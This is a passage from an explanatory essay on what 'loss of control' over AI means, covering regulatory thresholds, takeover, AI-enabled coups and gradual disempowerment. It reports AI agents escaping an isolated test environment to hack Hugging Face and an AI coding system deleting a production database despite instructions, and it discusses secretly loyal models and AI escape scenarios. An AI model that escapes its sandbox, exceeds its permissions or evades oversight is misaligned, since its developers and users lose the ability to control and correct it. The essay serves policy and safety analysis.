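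But humanity also heats the planet, and it would be strange to conclude that this is one of its goals. Chin and colleagues admit that inferring goals from behaviour is rather subjective. So it is hard to say how much control humanity has now, and therefore how much it could lose. Some writers' claim that we can't lose control because we never had it seems too strong, since imperfect control is still worth something. Governments have banned dangerous chemicals and put out oil fires, and they would notice if they no longer could.

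People can also make themselves look in control by wanting less. The people on the reserve in *Neanderthal Planet* might want only dinner and a warm bed, and get both every day. There are two reasons the definition might still not count them as in control. First, if the machines would provide dinner whatever the people did, dinner is a foregone conclusion, like the sunrise. Second, Chin and colleagues count it as a partial loss of control when someone can no longer set goals in a whole area of life, and the people on the reserve can't set any for the world outside it. But if they had stopped caring about that world, it would be hard to tell whether they couldn't set such goals or just didn't want to.

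### When is an AI system out of control?

Definitions of losing control over an AI system differ mostly on whether people can regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has one of the strictest definitions. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), that definition applies when general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

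The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this left it unclear whether a system was out of control if people could still stop it with great difficulty. Under the new wording, such a system is out of control if stopping it would be extremely costly.

Even permanent loss of control in this sense doesn't always mean losing influence over Earth. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says that cases where control can't be regained wouldn't all end in extinction or catastrophe, though one possible result is the "complete marginalization of humanity", which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. The paper also says the definition covers only scenarios with catastrophic or existential risk. But the program that looks for prime numbers fits the definition too, and it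 might never hurt anyone. One could answer that people would be foolish to assume that a program they couldn't stop would keep looking for primes.

The phrase "anyone's control" also matters. A dictator with an army of obedient robots still controls them, so his rule isn't a loss-of-control scenario, even if nobody else on Earth has any say.

The European Union's definition is much wider. Its Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to last. Stix and colleagues compare this definition with the Safety Report's using a real case, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's entire production database after being told not to change anything. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU's definition, because the user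 couldn't reliably direct the system, but it doesn't count under the Safety Report's, because regaining control was easy.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control even more broadly in some ways, since it would include any AI system that acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, calls the term "poorly defined to date". According to the study, a chatbot getting around one of its own safety rules is technically a loss of control.

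*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include cases where people passively give up control and have no clear path to regaining it, so AI systems don't have to fight for control.

### Three degrees of losing control

Instead of choosing one definition, Stix and colleagues rank cases by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. The result is three degrees:

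- *Deviation*: the event causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control*: the event does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: the event is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

A review of 130 works on the dangers of AI examined which degrees of loss of control researchers had in mind. It found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of the term, but only 12 were specific enough to allow an estimate of the cost. Four of those 12 end in human extinction. The others include engineered pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and a large war.

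They needed the costs because they use economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{damage in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

The damage scale is logarithmic. One dollar of damage scores 0, $550 trillion scores 100, and ten times as much damage always adds about 7 points. A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues got this threshold by adjusting a figure from a 2011 US government assessment for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

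The least expensive of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so none of them is merely a deviation. Stix and colleagues couldn't estimate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same score for persistence as for severity. A short disaster and a long one with the same total cost would therefore appear at the same point on their graph.

The bigger problem with measuring severity in dollars is that humans might lose influence over Earth without any economic loss. If AI systems took over every government and the economy then grew by 10% a year, the damage in dollars would be zero or less. Stix and colleagues place strict loss of control at the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. A permanent AI government would seem to be past that point, but their scale would rate it as less severe than a minor accident that required repairs.

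They acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect measure, and they leave human disempowerment out of their report because it is too uncertain for their method. They suggest that future researchers might measure health or wellbeing instead. Those measures would be better for many disasters, but they could miss a loss of human influence, because people who had lost it could still be healthy and happy.

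### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident mentioned in the first section, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), a review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part over six days. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they were running with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

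OpenAI lost control of these agents for a time. It had isolated them from the internet, but they got online anyway and carried out an attack it hadn't asked for. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company blames poor alignment as much as poor security. The behaviour behind the attack had first appeared more than two months earlier.

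People also missed a chance to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents but decided the test didn't need to stop. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop failed at the decision, since OpenAI had the information and could have acted on it.

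Humans then regained control. OpenAI contained the agents. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers, and it later added that the research groups METR and Redwood Research would examine how the models had behaved. The company also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

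This was a "loss of control" under the EU's definition, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its models, but not under the Safety Report's, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has reported, extremely costly. On Stix and colleagues' scale it was probably a deviation, unless the damage comes to more than $1.4 billion.

By any of these definitions, humans kept their influence over Earth. People decided what happened to the agents, who would investigate them and when training could resume. The agents were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test, which is a narrow goal in Bales's terms, and they weren't seeking anything like control of the planet.

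The incident is good evidence that a leading AI company can lose control of its systems for days, even after a warning, but much weaker evidence about whether people would regain control next time. These agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could shut them out once it knew what they were doing. A more capable system with a broader goal might have prepared for being shut out.

### Would a bloodless takeover count?

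Lawmakers and companies have written their own thresholds for dangerous AI. One way to test whether these cover a loss of influence over Earth is to apply them to a scenario in which AI systems come to write the laws, decide the court cases and command the armies of every country. Nobody dies or loses their house or savings, but people can never undo the change. This could happen through an escape, in which the systems evade their developers and install themselves, or through a handover, in which governments appoint the systems one by one until people can no longer dismiss them.

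In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to one of two results:

- more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or
- damaged or lost property costs its owners more than $1 billion.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

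The bloodless escape would meet the last of these conditions but not the requirement for harm, because nobody is dead or injured and people still have their property. If the systems had also seized a few large companies, that might count as a loss of property worth more than $1 billion, but the harm under the law would then be the loss of the companies, not the loss of influence. The handover would meet almost none of the conditions, because it causes no deaths, it takes place over many incidents, and the models don't evade anyone.

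The law could still help to prevent the escape, because an AI system that could seize every government could almost certainly also kill 51 people. A developer who took the risk of those deaths seriously would therefore have to deal with that system. The law would do much less about the handover, since a government might decide to rely on a model precisely because it is safe and obedient.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to always assess loss of control as one of four specified risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code sets no casualty or damage figure for loss of control. The escape would count under the Code's wording because humans could no longer direct the models or shut them down.

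The handover would count if people had lost the ability to shut the models down. It isn't clear whether they would still have that ability if engineers could switch the models off but everyone knew that hospitals and power stations would then fail within hours. There might also be hundreds of models from a dozen companies, with each company able to switch off its own models but none able to end the arrangement alone.

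Other parts of the Code could fill some of the gap. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* tells companies to look for further risks to society as a whole, such as risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. It also says that being difficult or impossible to reverse is a feature that can contribute to a systemic risk. If the AI systems had persuaded voters to accept the handover, as in the earlier example of the referendum on the courts, that might count as harmful manipulation.

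Meta's framework, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, concentrates on ways the company could lose its ability to understand and oversee its AI systems. Its examples of capabilities that could make this more likely include doing AI research autonomously, recognising a test, and behaving differently when monitored. An escape would probably involve several of these capabilities, but a handover might involve none, because governments could keep giving a model more power even if Meta understood it perfectly and watched everything it did.

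Other companies word the risk differently. Google DeepMind's framework is about models that could undermine human control, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such frameworks vary in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds, and what the company does when a model reaches one.

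These texts are meant to trigger precautions long before an AI apocalypse, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not defining one. A court can count 50 injured people, and a company can test whether a model notices that someone is monitoring it, but neither has an agreed way to measure humanity's influence over Earth. A threshold that applied only after people had lost that influence would also be useless, because no human regulator would be left to enforce it.

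But the figures can mislead readers who treat them as a ranking of what matters. A chemical attack that killed 51 people with an AI model's help would leave humanity in charge of the planet. California's definition would count that attack as a catastrophe, but not the peaceful and permanent replacement of every government on Earth by AI.

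## Does an AI have to seize power for humans to lose it?

Humans could lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. Other people could take it from them with the help of obedient machines, or everyone could give it away a little at a time because the machines did the work better. There are therefore three main routes, which differ in who ends up with the power:

- *AI takeover*: AI systems seize power and disempower humanity in doing so.
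- *Power concentration*: a small group of people uses AI to take power from everyone else.
- *Gradual disempowerment*: AI displaces humans in the economy, culture and the state until they have little influence left, and no one in particular has taken it.

AI systems could come to run a country's army, ministries and banks in different ways. In a takeover, the systems would lock out the generals and ministers. In a concentration of power, they would obey only the president. In gradual disempowerment, each office would buy AI systems because they were cheaper than staff, and nobody could name the day on which control passed to them.

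### Taking power with obedient machines

Anyone who wanted to rule a country by force has so far needed the help of many other people. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the building where the opposition had gathered.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If machines can fight, spy and run an administration, a leader no longer needs the cooperation of the people who used to do those jobs. They describe three dangers:

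- *Open loyalty to one person.* A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders, whether or not the orders are legal.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its customers. The army tests the model, finds nothing wrong and installs it.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a company or a government control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

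None of these requires an AI system with goals of its own. A more obedient system is more useful to the plotters. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and more than one institution to have access to the strongest systems. A military AI that refused an illegal order would help stop a coup, as the Soviet troops did in 1991.

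An attempt to concentrate power could also turn into an AI takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use humans to keep the systems in check while they did so. Misaligned systems could then keep the country for themselves. The commenter adds that if the systems handed it to the plotters instead, that would at least be a sign that alignment was working.

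Power could also concentrate without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI empowers whoever controls it by making other people less necessary, and that this could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, finds that AI's need for computing power has already made capital more concentrated. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes UK research in which the workers with the highest incomes relied least on wages and held the most wealth, so they would gain the most if AI shifted income from wages to capital.

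Being rich isn't the same as ruling, because the rich still need courts to protect their property, and voters can tax them. But if the owners of AI also came to supply the government's police, soldiers and civil servants, it would be difficult to tax them against their will.

### How everyone could lose power with nobody taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want. For example, a woman in a rich city can buy a coffee whenever she likes. Farmers, sailors and baristas supply it, mostly for their own benefit, and she can pay for it because somebody pays her to work.

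People keep these systems useful to them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they can't serve people too badly for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it seems to and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the US, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because one describes who earns the money and the other who spends it. So the American economy consists mainly of humans making things for other humans.

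Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states introduced public schooling and wider political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, people will have much less other work to move on to.

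In October 2026, CBS News brought the argument to a mass audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. In its example, you run a company that makes hammers. You have known your workers for years and don't want to fire them, but a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper, and most customers don't care who made their hammer. You must buy the robots too or go out of business.

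Employment rules also encourage employers to replace people with AI. An employer has to pay a human the minimum wage and contribute to her social security, while few comparable rules apply to software. Human skills could decline even before AI is good enough to replace them, because a student who thinks AI will soon handle tax law has little reason to spend six years learning it, and law firms have little reason to train her.

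Once companies and governments stop needing people, people's deliberate attempts to influence them have less effect. A strike works because the employer loses money while nobody is working. If software does the work, a strike no longer causes that loss. A boycott hurts a company less when humans are only a small part of its market.

Votes could lose their influence in a less obvious way, while elections continued. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was. The police and the army would no longer contain people who might refuse an order. A government that got its money from AI companies would also lose less by ignoring everyone else. Speaking to CBS News, Kulveit compared such governments to oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most of their citizens for taxes.

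Culture has also depended on people. A sect that forbids its members to eat soon dies out because they starve. If AI systems write most of the songs, news and sermons, and also make up much of the audience, an idea could spread widely even if it was terrible for humans.

A small example of a cultural pattern spreading through machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote so much about it that their accounts entered the training data of later models. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread without people deciding to pass it on.

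Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state can make each other worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people. Even a good remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

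None of this requires a plot. Each AI system could do exactly what its buyer asked, so testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the problem.

### Richer and less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people are at least as well off as before but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

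Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year. Humans get 90 of them as wages, profits and pensions, and AI systems with their own bank accounts get 10. The human population stays the same.

| | Total income | Humans' income | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Absolute disempowerment | 2,000 | 180, but necessities cost three times as much | 9% |

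In the second row, people have twice as much money as at the start and may be very pleased. But if a town and an AI company both want a stretch of riverbank, the town now usually loses the auction. In the third row, AI systems have bid up the price of land, energy and food, so 180 buys only as many necessities as 60 did at the start. People can now buy a third fewer necessities than at the start, although the economy is twenty times as large.

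In other areas too, relative disempowerment can look like success. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Under an AI-run government, crime might fall and offices might answer letters the same day, but citizens would find it harder and harder to change anything.

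The second row wouldn't necessarily be an AI apocalypse. People with 18% of the income could still control the courts and the army, and could vote to take some of the rest. It would become one if they lost those powers too, even if nobody ever got as poor as in the third row.

The table counts profits as human income whenever a human owns the company. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) expresses AI's share in a formula that makes the same choice:

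$$S = \frac{w_{AGI}L_{AGI} + r_{K_{AGI}}K_{AGI}}{Y}$$

The top line is what AI systems earn from their work and from capital they own, and Y is everyone's total income. In the second row, S is 820/1,000, or 0.82. If humans owned all the machines and the machines earned nothing for themselves, S would be zero, even if no human had a job and a single family owned everything. So a fall in workers' share of income doesn't by itself show that AI systems are getting richer.

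### What the economics supports

Labour's share of income has been less stable than the 60% figure suggests. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses official US data in which the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports a fall of about 19% from a peak in 1960, and attributes it to globalisation, automation and later the rise of a few dominant firms. Most of the decline happened before generative AI arrived, so generative AI can't have caused it.

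These figures show that labour's share can fall a long way without anyone planning to reduce it. But Americans could still vote and strike in 2019, so a fall of this size is not enough to end human influence.

Some models produce the pattern in the second row of the table. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35% and total output by about 1.38%. Because output grows faster than wages, labour's share falls by about 1%. *Resolving the automation paradox* also estimates that more automation would raise average wages while lowering labour's share, though some workers could lose and inequality would rise. Both results are calculated from assumptions about the economy, so they show that the pattern is possible but not that AI is already causing it.

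Under other models, human labour might never become worthless. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) compares how fast automation shrinks the range of tasks that need a human with how fast better tools and more capital can raise the value of the remaining human work. If the range halved every ten years while pay for the remaining tasks doubled, total labour income would stay level. That would protect people from absolute disempowerment better than from relative disempowerment, because their income would become a tiny share of an economy that keeps growing.

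*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds a way for the share itself to survive. It divides production into mental work, X<sub>c</sub>, and physical work, X<sub>p</sub>:

$$Y = A\,X_c^{\,1-\beta}X_p^{\,\beta}$$

Suppose AI can do all the mental work, but some essential physical task always needs a human. In a competitive economy, workers then receive a fixed share β of all income (say, 30%), however much computing power there is. They would also keep the power to strike, since nothing could be made without them. But this depends on robots never learning that task, and the workers' share could disappear if they did.

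Governments might also find it harder to raise revenue from an automated economy than the comparison with oil states implies. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. Automation moves income from labour to capital, which strains public budgets, and the strain is worse if foreigners own the new machines. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the problem. A government in this position would have to decide whom to tax instead before it could do without workers' taxes, and its citizens would still have a say in that decision.

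The evidence is weakest for the step from money to political power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses oil states to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis live comfortably but have almost no say in how their country is run, so they illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

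Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from workers. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals and pay income tax, so it is an imperfect test. No country has yet been able to do without its people, so there is no direct evidence of how a government would act if it could.

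### Couldn't people put a stop to it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post presented as very rough notes, raises several objections to the argument, including that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. A coup may be too late to stop by the time it is visible, but people could watch gradual disempowerment happen, come to understand it better than anyone does today, and use AI to help fix it. The powerful would also have an enormous incentive to act if even they were about to lose everything.

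Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, for leaving out how people would react. He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might revolt years before it could. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks the biggest disruptions could come from it as well as from AI itself.

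In an ordinary crisis, people can complain to a newspaper, take a company to court or vote for someone else. Gradual disempowerment would weaken these ways of responding. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* asks whether today's societies are as well aligned with people's interests as the argument assumes. If people are already bad at recognising when institutions fail them, a smaller loss of influence could leave them unable to respond.

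Lost skills could be another obstacle. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that nobody may then be able to repair an AI system that goes wrong. She recommends "strategic friction", which means building in points where a human has to do part of the work.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. A country that kept humans in charge at great expense could fall behind one that didn't, so the limits would need international agreement.

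The objection refutes the idea that people would gradually lose power without resisting. It is a less convincing reason to wait, because protests and strikes work best while governments and employers still need the people taking part.

### Wouldn't the owners stay in charge?

The same post argues that humans would keep their economic power even without wages, because people would own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they earn wages, companies can make more copies of them until competition pushes their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, which leaves them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that when an AI runs a company that humans own, the owners have no reason to let it spend the company's assets however it likes.

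One of the paper's authors replied in the post's comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another reply pointed out that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who lived entirely off shares would be in the pensioner's position.

Owning things may not be enough in a fast-changing economy, either. Eighteenth-century English landowners ran the country without doing much work, but they later lost ground to industrialists because their wealth was in land rather than industry. Kulveit and colleagues take this example from Beren Millidge. The post's answer is that people could have AI systems invest for them, as venture capitalists do for their clients.

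Owners might also lose control of what they still legally own. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King can't decide how the money it collects is spent. Similarly, AI systems might run a company in the name of an owner who no longer understands it and never overrules them.

A commenter objected that the British kings' loss of power was more like a takeover than a slow, peaceful drift. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. The objection is fair about how the kings lost power, but the example still shows that someone can own or command a thing on paper and have no control over it.

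The post's hardest question is why the few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. If they had honest, superintelligent advisers, the advisers would warn them beforehand, and so few people could surely agree on a way to stop it.

The paper's authors gave several reasons why they might not:

- A ministry's AI systems might serve the ministry as an institution, so that the minister only rubber-stamped what they did.
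- Leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards.
- Rivals might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating.
- Safer AI might also perform worse, in which case anyone who insisted on it would fall behind.

Whether these reasons hold without misaligned AI depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, one of the authors thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen. If it means that the system carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that it couldn't. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the definition, but not all of it, because the post's author was still much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI after adopting the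 first, weaker definition.

### Is it the least likely route?

The post guesses that all humans losing power despite solving alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even when AI systems are aligned with their users and developers. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

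These are personal judgments, and the figures don't measure the same thing. Critch's figure includes extinction. The post's figure covers only futures in which alignment is solved and no human keeps any power, so it excludes many ways ordinary people could lose out. Its author finds it much more plausible that the process would cause *most* humans to lose power while a few owners and officials keep theirs.

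The author also tried to construct the strongest case for gradual disempowerment with AI that was somewhat misaligned but didn't seek power. In that scenario, competition rewards people who hand more and more over to AI, even though the AI gives them only a little of what it produces and uses the rest for its own ends. They come to believe this is fine and prefer AI systems that agree with them to ones that warn them. The author found the scenario more convincing than expected, but still thought change on that scale was unlikely.

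### Does rule by a few humans count?

Suppose a thousand people own all the AI systems on Earth, and the systems obey them. The other eight billion have food and housing but no influence over anything. Have humans been disempowered?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a broad notion of human disempowerment that would include this case. It describes how economic power could concentrate among the owners of AI and turn into political power, until most people's interests had little effect on major decisions. By contrast, humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised under Bales's definition, just as it wouldn't be under a single human dictator, though the thousand might well dominate everyone else.

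His definition makes clear that humans, not AI systems, make the decisions. This matters because human rulers need air and food, so they have a reason to keep Earth habitable, and most care about some other people. They also grow old, and their heirs may quarrel or turn out kinder. But the definition leaves out how little this difference could matter to the eight billion, who would have no more say under the thousand than under a machine.

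The broad definition captures their situation but doesn't specify who has the power. Someone who hears that "humanity has been disempowered" can't tell whether to look for plotters, a rogue AI system or bad incentives. The choice of definition also affects estimates of likelihood. If rule by a few counts, then the process that the post's author finds convincing leads to human disempowerment, and gradual disempowerment looks much less far-fetched than the tenfold figure implies.

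Measuring human influence with a single number still requires deciding whose influence counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and acknowledges that this leaves open how people share that influence. A world with a thousand all-powerful owners could score close to 1 or close to 0, depending on whose agency the assessors counted.

Rule by a thousand people isn't an AI apocalypse as long as they are really in charge, because AI hasn't taken humans' place. It could become one without anyone noticing. If the thousand let AI systems choose their investments, write their laws and command their guards, their orders might eventually have as little effect as a constitutional monarch's wishes have on tax collection.

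## When is a loss of influence an existential catastrophe?

A loss of human influence over Earth is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI takeover and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, because they value different things in the future or care about different beings.

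### Potential, not deaths

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord warns of mistakes from which humanity could never recover. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

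Neither definition mentions how many people die. Bostrom explains why with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people could live on it at any one time, for about a century each, the number of future lives would be

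$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16}$$

So a peaceful world in which everyone lived to ninety might be an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruled out anything much better, while a war that killed nearly eight billion people might not be one if it left that possibility open.

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, using the idea of "technological maturity", which means having nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible:

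- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets there.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity gets there in a way that can only ever produce a small part of the value it could have had.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

A world that AI systems ran badly would probably be what Bostrom calls a "flawed realisation", since the systems could well be very good at developing technology. One of his examples is a rich and capable machine civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

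*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that an earlier version of Bostrom's definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because it leaves out disasters that cause mass suffering but not extinction. That isn't quite right, since the definition also counts permanent losses of potential. But the objection has some force, because Bostrom uses the category to set priorities. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives (10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 100 million). If people decide what to work on this way, they will give far more weight to a loss of influence that counts as an existential catastrophe than to one that doesn't.

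### Whose potential?

Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" would include AI. He chose the term because he sees no reason to think that what is valuable depends on biological species. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer have children with today's humans, the result might be an improvement, and he thinks that permanently ruling out such changes could itself be an existential catastrophe.

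Ord says that "humanity" should include any new moral agents we create. He concentrates on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, focuses instead on intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), which she thinks make humans special. In her view, replacement by AI needn't be a catastrophe if the AI has both. She adds that replacement by AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe either, if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

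A galaxy full of blissful machines that never ask whether anything they do is right would probably pass Greaves's test, because the machines are intelligent and sentient. Bostrom would ask whether that future lacked some crucial ingredient other than happiness. Under Ord's test, the machines don't count as humanity because they aren't moral agents. Their happiness could still count as part of what humanity had achieved, but nobody would be left who could look at the world and try to improve it, which is the loss Ord says he fears.

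Machines that feel nothing but reliably act on moral reasons might well count as humanity on Ord's view, while for Greaves their value would lie in what they did for beings that can feel.

None of the three tests depends on whether *Homo sapiens* is still in charge. If AI successors replaced humans and flourished, the result could therefore be an AI apocalypse without being an existential catastrophe. Anyone who thinks it matters that humans in particular have a future would need either a different definition or an argument that a future without human influence can't be very good.

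Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase "humanity (or its 'descendants')" when describing whose potential matters, which excludes any unrelated species that might evolve on Earth after humans are gone. This wording makes little difference to whether AI counts, because people would have built it.

### How permanent is permanent?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October 2026, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki distinguish three endpoints:

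- *Human extinction*, in the sense used earlier.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse*: people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent human disempowerment*: humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, along with every realistic way to get it back.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Ord's book *The Precipice* gives almost the same list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. The third items differ because nobody would choose to live in a dystopia, but people could be permanently disempowered and still be healthy, rich and fairly cheerful, as in relative disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this existential only if the loss of influence were large enough to curtail humanity's potential. They admit that this involves judging which forms of influence matter.

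They also separate how much influence people have now from the chance that people can avoid or undo a permanent loss. Current influence is the rating of human agency from 0 to 1 mentioned earlier. The other quantity is a probability, given that some hazardous process is under way:

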